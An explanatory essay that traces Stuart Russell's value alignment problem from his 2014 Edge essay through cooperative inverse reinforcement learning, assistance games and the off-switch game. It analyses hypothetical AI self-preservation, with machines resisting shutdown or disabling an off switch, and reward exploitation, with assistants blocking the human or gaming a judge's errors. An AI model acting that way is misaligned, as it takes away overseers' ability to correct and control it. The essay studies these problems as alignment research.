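# Stuart Russell's value alignment problem, from the 2014 essay to Human Compatible

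## What did Russell mean by the value alignment problem, and where did the phrase come from?

The value alignment problem is the problem of making a machine's objective match what people actually want. The phrase spread through AI research after November 2014, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell used it in a short essay for the website Edge. He wrote that AI researchers had worked on making machines better at achieving objectives, whatever those objectives were, and that this would become dangerous as the machines improved. He and his colleagues formulated the problem as a mathematical game in 2016, and he based a general proposal for AI on it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

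Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, so he was criticizing a way of building machines that his own book teaches.

### Utility functions, and how to infer one from behaviour

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Outcomes are usually uncertain, so a rational agent weighs each number by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. That total is the action's expected utility:

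EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a dry walk with an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Taking it guarantees 8, so she takes it. At a 10% chance of rain, leaving it has an expected utility of 9, so she leaves it. The calculation takes the utilities as given, whether or not they are right, and in AI the designer supplies them.

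When an agent acts many times in sequence, researchers usually use a reward function, which gives a number at each step, and the agent tries to get the largest total. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a machine learns to do this by trial and error. In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts from the behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it.

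An observer can infer how the woman feels about carrying an umbrella from her choices. She takes it when the chance of rain is 30% and leaves it when the chance is 10%. If staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to her and getting wet is worth 0, the first choice shows that she values walking with the umbrella at 7 or more, and the second that she values it at 9 or less. More observations would narrow the range.

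Her choices would never narrow the possibilities to one reward function. If all her rewards were doubled, she would behave identically. If they were all zero, every choice would be equally good, so her behaviour would fit that function too. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this degeneracy and treated it as the key issue. They described the whole set of reward functions under which an observed way of acting is optimal, then gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Two need the agent's complete policy, meaning its choice in every situation; the third needs only a finite sample of its behaviour. They preferred the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. They also added an adjustable penalty which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours functions that reward only a few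 states. These conventions are sensible, but they don't ensure that the chosen function matches what the person values, and the method assumes that the person acts optimally.

### The argument of "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell's 2014 essay was a reply to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), published on Edge on 14 November. Lanier described the fear of machines taking over as a kind of religious story laid over a set of useful algorithms. He thought the danger came from the actuator, the physical device that does the damage. If cheap killer drones become common, he argued, it hardly matters whether a program or a disaffected teenager sends them out.

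Russell opened with an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as moonshine, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell conceded that this proved nothing about AI, but it did show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. He thought a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal risk was reason enough to act.

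Russell's own argument concerns machines that make high-quality decisions, whether or not they are conscious. Quality here means expected utility under a function that, presumably, a human designer wrote down. Russell saw two problems. First, the function may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will act to keep itself running and to gain physical and computing resources, because being switched off or running short of resources would make it less likely to complete its task. It needs no survival instinct to behave this way. Russell credited Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who had made this second argument earlier.

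The danger comes when a machine has a flawed objective and that objective gives it good reasons to keep anyone from changing it. Neither is very alarming alone. A machine that protects itself is protecting something people want if its objective is exactly right, and people can stop and repair a flawed machine that doesn't resist.

This also answers Lanier, at least in part. Russell pointed to a machine connected through the internet to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. Such a machine already has its actuators, and only the quality of its decisions varies. Lanier also argued that no algorithm of 2014 was good enough to run such an attack. Russell had no need to dispute this, since his argument was about what would follow if AI research succeeded.

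Russell's remedy was to change the field's goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He noted that nobody in the field was then calling for regulation of basic research. He compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers regard as part of their job. He added that "the value alignment problem" would need solving even for fairly unintelligent systems that work among people.

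### When does leaving something out do harm?

In the essay, Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. He added that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, who got what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

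Suppose Midas has 100 units of goods, each either gold or food. He needs both, so his true utility is the amount of gold multiplied by the amount of food, but he tells the machine only about gold.

| Gold (counted) | Food (not counted) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 95 | 5 | 475 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The machine gains gold at every step. Midas also becomes better off up to the halfway point, and he is no worse off than when he began until gold reaches 80. A weak optimiser, or one that somebody stops early, would therefore look like a success.

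Small changes to the story remove the harm. If the extra gold came from a mine and used up nothing needed for food, the machine would gain nothing by reducing the food. If Midas were a merchant who valued a unit of gold and a unit of food equally, food would still go to zero, but he would lose nothing because his total would be 100 at every split. If 40 units of food were locked away, the machine would stop at 60 gold and 40 food, worth 2,400, which is more than at the starting point. Russell was right to say "often", because the claim holds only under certain conditions.

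Seven years later, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out the conditions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy, an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes share a resource constraint, so increasing one leaves less room for the others. They first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the robot could trade a little of it for more of something the proxy includes. They remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", as in the merchant's case.

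Their main theorem gives a condition under which the outcome is bad. If, for every level of utility, however low, the set of feasible world states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded), then fully optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility to or below any chosen level, provided some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. Compactness here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, a robot can maximise some proxy while the human's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

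Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition in many cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources required. The guarantee holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases and eventually falls towards zero, if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, and if every extra unit costs at least some fixed minimum. Much of what people care about plausibly meets these conditions.

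They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but can put only two of the four into the proxy. Whichever two the designer picks, utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The numbers are invented, so the example shows how the mechanism works but is not evidence about any real platform.

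The same model has two possible solutions. If the robot holds every unmentioned attribute fixed, gains on a suitably chosen proxy also make the human better off, though nobody knows how to make a machine leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. The human can also revise the proxy at regular intervals, building it each time from whatever they currently care about most. If the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to react, these revisions guarantee improvement until the attributes competing for a place in the proxy matter equally. The robot must also not interfere with the revisions, which Russell's point about self-preservation suggests it might.

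### Better at making decisions, or making better decisions

Russell restated the problem in his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015. He wrote that being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips might invent astonishing technology on the way to turning the reachable universe into paper clips, but its decisions would still be "just plain dumb". AI had inherited the habit of taking the utility function as given from economics and operations research, so when things went wrong, the fault lay with whoever wrote the function. Russell objected that nobody would accept this excuse from a person, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

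Russell suggested that machines might learn human values through a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee learns that the owner sometimes values coffee, while a robot with an English owner might learn the same about tea. The robot learns its part in a joint problem whose solution is good for the human, rather than coming to want coffee itself and competing with its owner for it.

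Russell did not think this would be easy. People are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and their values differ from place to place. Nor did anyone know how far greater capability would magnify the damage from a small error in the values a machine had learned. He gave five reasons for optimism all the same:

- Films, books and direct observation hold a vast record of what people do and, just as usefully, of what other people think of it.
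- Machines can share what they learn, to the extent that human values are shared.
- Companies that want to sell household robots and self-driving cars have a strong economic motive to solve the problem.
- Learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
- A machine that begins with very broad priors about human values, and is averse to risk, ought to consult people before it does anything serious.

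The fourth is the most doubtful. A learner with a wrong theory of physics eventually makes a wrong prediction and can correct the theory. But Ng and Russell had shown that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly, so a learner that infers the wrong one may never discover the error.

Most of Russell's later work builds on the fifth. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to the possibilities before it sees evidence, and a broad one rules out very little. For example, a robot might think it 90% likely that its owner would enjoy a trimmed hedge, worth 10, and 10% likely that the owner would hate it, a loss of 50. Trimming is still worth doing on average, at 9 − 5 = 4, but a risk-averse robot gives the possible loss extra weight, so it asks first. Russell imagined this on a grand scale, with machines holding long conversations with people and exploring their history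 and literature before acting. In 2015 he hoped such machines would behave this way, but he offered no proof.

Russell's slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, titled *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, cover the same ground in more technical terms. Russell lists "Cooperative IRL" under the heading of value alignment and describes it as learning a reward function for several agents whose Nash equilibria are best for the humans. (In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own strategy.) Cooperative IRL is also the name of the 2016 game. The slides are undated. They quote a 2014 magazine article, so they are no older than that, but they don't show whether they came before the game.

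### The open letter of 2015

In January 2015 many of the best-known people in AI, including Russell, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed an open letter expressing a milder version of the concern. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

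CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported over 70 signatures on the letter on 11 January 2015. The text on the institute's page gives over 8,000, and a counter on the same page stood at 11,251 in September 2026. That page dates the letter 28 October 2015, which cannot be right if CSER reprinted it in January.

The letter does not use the phrase "value alignment". The substance is in the longer document that accompanied it, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which divides the computer science research into four parts. Verification concerns whether the builders built the system correctly, and validity concerns whether it was the right system to build. Security involves keeping out people who would manipulate the system, and control concerns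 whether anyone can fix it if it turns out wrong once it is running.

Value alignment belongs mostly under validity. Engineers may prove that a system will meet its requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions, but the requirements may still be wrong. In an example borrowed from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Russell and colleagues point out that no proof can catch such a mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

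In the part on long-term research, they say that "aligning" the values of powerful systems with our own is difficult because writing down our preferences across broad domains may be impractical. Their quotation marks suggest that the term had not settled yet, and the phrase "value alignment" does not appear in the version that *AI Magazine* published on 31 December 2015. They add that even a utility function that captured an entire body of law would be far beyond current methods and unsatisfactory in practice, since legislators count on people to interpret the law with background values that a machine may lack. They name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as one approach that might work. In the part on control, they list the problem of systems that would avoid being switched off or given a new purpose.

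### Where the phrase came from

Most of the evidence about the phrase's origin comes from people's memories. In the online discussion *when was the term ai alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long worked on the risks of superhuman AI, recalled that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Another participant remembered hearing MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, credit Russell with the name. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an undated entry on a website that explains the field, also states that Russell coined "value alignment problem".

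Russell himself apparently disagrees, since another participant in the discussion reported asking him at an event and said he denied coining the problem's name. The denial has some support in print, because Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter wrote about "value alignment" between users and software agents in a 2002 paper. Few people read that paper, and it is unknown whether Russell had it in mind. The fairest reading is that he popularized the phrase, whether or not he coined it.

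Bensinger's dates are more reliable than his memory of the conversation because he took them from MIRI's drafts. On 23 October 2014, drafts of its research agenda still used MIRI's older term, "Friendly AI", but by 20 November they used "aligned AI". Russell's essay appeared in the second half of November. The essay and the change in the drafts came so close together that a private exchange is a more likely link than MIRI's staff reading the essay and immediately rewriting their agenda.

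MIRI shortened "value alignment" to "alignment". As Bensinger remembers it, the staff did not want readers to think that teaching a machine values was the whole problem. He himself also objected that "value alignment" can sound as if humans and machines each have values and should compromise. On Arbital, the shorter term accordingly covers all research on getting good outcomes from advanced AI, and the value alignment problem is its main subproblem.

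The shorter term, "alignment", spread. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment* sometime between 2016 and 2018, and a newsletter and a research forum with "alignment" in their names followed in 2018. Russell never used the word consistently. He later preferred terms such as "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control", which appears in the subtitle of *Human Compatible*.

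## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning turn the problem into mathematics?

In August 2016 Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), headed by Russell. CHAI describes its goal as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", since machines more capable than people may find solutions that nobody can predict or reverse. On 29 August, in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), it announced its first major funding, a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project.

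The founding group included the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, along with two researchers at Cornell and two at Michigan. Value alignment came first on Open Philanthropy's published list of likely research topics, with IRL as the example of a method. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, so the grant covered only part of the plan.

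In 2016 Russell, Abbeel, Dragan and a graduate student, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, proposed a formal definition of the value alignment problem. Their paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a game for two players, a human and a robot.

### Two faults in plain IRL

A robot can use IRL to infer a person's reward function by watching her, but it should not adopt that function as its own. As Russell pointed out in 2015, the robot should not come to want her coffee for itself. Designers can avoid this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising reward for the human, which it gets better at as it learns what she wants.

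It is harder to fix the assumption that she behaves as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would stop to explain these things, and a good learner would ask what the steam button does and try making a cup, even an undrinkable one. Plain IRL allows for neither, because the robot only watches.

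### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the possible values of θ, a parameter that represents what the human wants and stays fixed during the game
- R, a reward function that gives a number for each state and pair of actions, once θ is filled in
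- P₀, the prior over starting states and values of θ
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random from the prior, P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step they see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the best pair of policies maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ).

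The robot's reward therefore depends on θ, which it doesn't know. It does better by learning about θ, and the human does better by helping it learn. Nobody has to add a separate reward for teaching or learning, since each happens whenever it increases the original reward.

Economists study a similar problem in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has interests of his own. The robot in a CIRL game has no interests of its own, so all misalignment comes from what it doesn't know. But the model assumes that the robot's payoff is the human's reward, and building such a robot is a separate problem.

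### Paperclips and staples

In the worked example, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she does what is best on her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot using IRL can infer only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and 50 of each would be worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. To her they are worth 45.9, less than the 50 she would have got from 50 of each.

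If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn. The robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The same calculation shows how strong her preference must be before she should act on it. If she makes two staples, the pair end up with 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, they end up with 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The two values are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives a lower limit of θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these limits she should make one of each, whereas a purely efficient demonstrator would do so only when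 θ is exactly 0.5.

Her signal works well because it covers almost exactly the range of θ, from 4/9 to 5/9, in which 50 of each is the robot's best choice. Averaged over all values of θ, though, the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.3.

### Three theorems and an experiment

The example proves that expert demonstration, in which the human maximises her immediate reward, is not always her best response to a robot that expects it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot.

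"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also proves that once the human has stopped acting and the robot can learn nothing more, the robot should maximise reward for the mean θ under its posterior. Suppose the human makes two staples only when θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples should then act as if θ were 1/6, however uncertain it remains. In 2015 Russell hoped that machines unsure of human values would consult people first, but in this model a robot has no reason to be cautious unless it can still learn something.

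The remaining theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues makes the game easier to solve. When two players both hold private information, each has to reason about everything the other may have seen, and general methods for such problems take doubly exponential time. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ. They prove that the game can be rewritten as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. This decision-maker acts as a coordinator, choosing the robot's action and giving the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. As a result, the robot needs to remember only its current posterior, not the whole history of play.

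The experiment took place on a simulated grid, where the human steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random position and acted alone. The reward at each point depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map. Both players knew where the features were, but only the human knew how much each was worth. The robot learned by a standard form of IRL. The human gave either an expert demonstration or an instructive one, which gave up some reward to help the robot estimate θ more accurately.

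Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of reward parameters for each number of features. The instructive kind did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001), including the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. In one case they illustrate, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about other areas. The instructive path visits both areas with high reward.

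They also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and it did best with an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching the human. If it expects perfect behaviour, many values of θ lead to the same path, so the human has no way to show it which value is right.

The human in the experiments was a program that knew how the robot learned. The theory makes an even stronger assumption. It defines an optimal pair of policies as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players in this way "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave to future work how two independent players could arrive at matching policies. They also warn that the simplified problem may still be computationally very hard.

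### Relaxing the assumptions

Much of the later work on these games, which researchers now usually call assistance games, deals with those two limits. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) worked on the computing time in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a human and a robot prepare a meal, and each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing at each step. With two possible recipes, the coordinator has 4² = 16 rules to consider for the human, a number that would rise to over a million with ten recipes.

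Malik and colleagues avoided this by using the fact that the human knows θ. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it has the robot's planned response to any action she might take. It can then calculate her best action without considering every other rule she might follow. This made finding exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster. The method also lets the human make mistakes, provided the robot knows how her choices depend on the value of each action. A common assumption is that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

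People also don't always know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she finds rewarding through trial and error.

Two papers from July 2026 deal with coordination. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how badly a robot can do if it assumes that the human ignores it. They consider two shapes that a human and a robot might build from blocks. At one point shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Let b be the robot's prior probability for A. A human who wants A will certainly place her block at the side, and one who wants B will do so half the time, so after seeing a block at the side, the robot's posterior for A is

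b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, this is still below 1/2, and the robot completes B whatever she does. A robot that expects her to choose with its reaction in mind can avoid this mistake, because someone who wanted B would have reason to build upwards, so a block at the side is evidence that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this kind of reasoning lets the robot identify the human's goal in a single step. They acknowledge earlier doubts about how well such a robot would cope with people who aren't trying to teach it.

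In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, study a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and learn to coordinate without an agreed code. Each runs a separate learning algorithm. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee assumes that the human follows a prescribed algorithm that plans for both players, which few people would do, and that the assistant sees the reward after every round.

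### Learning and helping at the same time

In reward learning, a system usually first estimates the reward function and then optimises the estimate. Shah and colleagues compared this approach with assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' summary of the result, the assistant satisfies human preferences better.

In the cooking game, a sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Both meals need meat, so the robot can prepare it before knowing which meal the human wants. If she adds tomatoes, the robot adds more. If she adds bread, the robot adds a second portion, because someone who wanted soup would probably have started with the tomatoes. A system that had to finish learning before it acted would have wasted the first step.

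Until recently, researchers had solved such games only with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the building game Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan of the house to be built. The human and the assistant share a reward of +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one.

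PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with several modifications, it contributed only about 7% of the house. One modification was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building.

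Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. The share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

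The choice of simulated human also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight ways of modelling their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than the people did and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated people predicted well but built too slowly, so the team chose one that combined imitation with planning.

They then tested the assistant on people, who each built the same house alone and with different assistants. On a five-point helpfulness scale, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, an expert human 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate the expert 1.7. Participants needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they liked the way it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the others.

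### Chatbots and human feedback

Laidlaw and colleagues see assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a model's responses, developers fit a reward function to their judgments, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. In an assistance game, the human takes part in the task instead of only judging responses, and the assistant's reward depends on whether it achieves her goal, regardless of what she thinks of its work.

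Suppose a chatbot writes a program with a bug that the user doesn't notice. A rater might approve it, so RLHF can reward work that merely looks good. If the hidden goal in an assistance game is a set of tests that the program must pass, the bug lowers the assistant's reward. RLHF also usually compares single responses, so training does little to encourage a model to ask a question now to give a better answer later, whereas an assistance game rewards the outcome of the whole conversation.

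This is a good argument, but the Minecraft study didn't test it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their method with imitation of an expert, the stage of training that comes before RLHF. They didn't run a full RLHF baseline, partly because it is hard to judge a single action such as a step to the left.

"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" suggests that, to train chatbots, one language model could play the user and another could judge whether the assistant had completed the user's task. The judge's verdicts would then be a proxy for what people want, and an assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Success in training also wouldn't show that the assistant keeps track of its uncertainty about the user. AssistanceZero has a separate output for its beliefs about the goal, which an ordinary chatbot lacks.

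*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) applies the theory to existing language models, without retraining them, by treating a conversation as an assistance game. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list and weight several things the user might mean. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble.

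Suppose an assistant is 60% sure what a user means. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking a question that would settle the matter subtracts 0.1 for the user's effort. Asking is worth 0.9 and answering at once only 0.6, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong answer, and doing so also subtracts only 0.1, answering at once is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, so the assistant should answer without asking.

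Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks in which each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, when users could correct an answer afterwards, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions when set to a higher reasoning effort, and seemed to use the extra reasoning on the answer itself.

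REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and its users in these tests were language models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which simulated users of this kind are more predictable, cooperative and orderly than real people. This matters a lot for assistance games, because the assistant learns what people want through its model of how they behave.

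An AI system can also assist a person without inferring their goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained to increase how much the user's own actions affect what happens next. In a user study, programmers preferred it to a baseline assistant.

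## Does uncertainty about its objective make a machine accept correction?

In his 2014 essay, Russell warned that a capable machine would act to keep itself running. But in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), he and his three co-authors on the CIRL paper concluded that a machine unsure of its objective has a reason to leave its off switch alone, provided it expects people to use the switch sensibly.

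### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. As in a CIRL game, the robot's payoff is the same as hers. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing her, for example by disabling its off switch. She gets U.
- It can switch itself off. She gets 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. If she lets it go ahead she gets U, and if she switches it off she gets 0.

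A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives her the benefit of a good action and spares her a bad one, so the robot can never do better by acting at once or switching itself off. By the main theorem, waiting is strictly best whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

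Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory. Free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, and it helps if it might change the decision. Here the human's choice shows the robot whether U is above or below zero, and that information is worth 7 − 1 = 6.

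A random shutdown carries no such information. If lightning switched the robot off 30% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the robot would do better to act at once. The robot has a reason to wait only if it treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence about its objective. A robot that is already certain of U learns nothing from her decision, so it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if she might choose wrongly.

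### What if the human makes mistakes?

Suppose she makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or harmful. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1, the value of acting at once, only when e is below 6/13, or about 46%. The robot should therefore defer to her even if her judgment is not much better than a coin toss.

Now suppose the robot has learned more and puts the probability of harm at 0.01. Acting at once is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7, while waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 2%. She is as reliable as before, but the robot has less to learn from her.

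A fixed error rate is a simplification. The human in the paper is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. She lets the robot go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. If β is 10, she wrongly stops the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only 12% of the time. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper proves that the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

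Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The slope is how fast the probability that the human allows the action rises with U. She corrects the robot when she overrules what it would have done by itself. The second term is the utility the robot would lose if her corrections were random. The first term is the utility it gains because they aren't random, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

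Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to know when to stop it, so offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, since a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. In the paper's calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered that value, and lowered it more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumptions of a normal distribution and a particular pattern of mistakes in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*. They solved the game for any belief and any kind of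 human irrationality, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Fully updated deference

An objection associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with the fall from 46% to 2%. The Arbital entry *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts that a robot may defer to people while they know more than it does about its goal, but argues that the robot can learn what they know by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer and pursues whatever goal it has arrived at.

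The problem may arise earlier, because a robot that expects to learn more can plan for it. Suppose the robot in the example could disable its switch, study the human until it knew whether the action was harmful, and then decide. This would be worth 7 on average. Waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth only 7 − 1.3 = 5.7, so the robot disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the limitation that, in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective.

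The Arbital entry argues that giving the robot doubts that no observation could ever settle would not make it accept correction. If nothing people do can tell the robot about its goal, then neither can their reaching for the switch. The robot would act on the average of the remaining possibilities, as the posterior-mean theorem for CIRL also implies.

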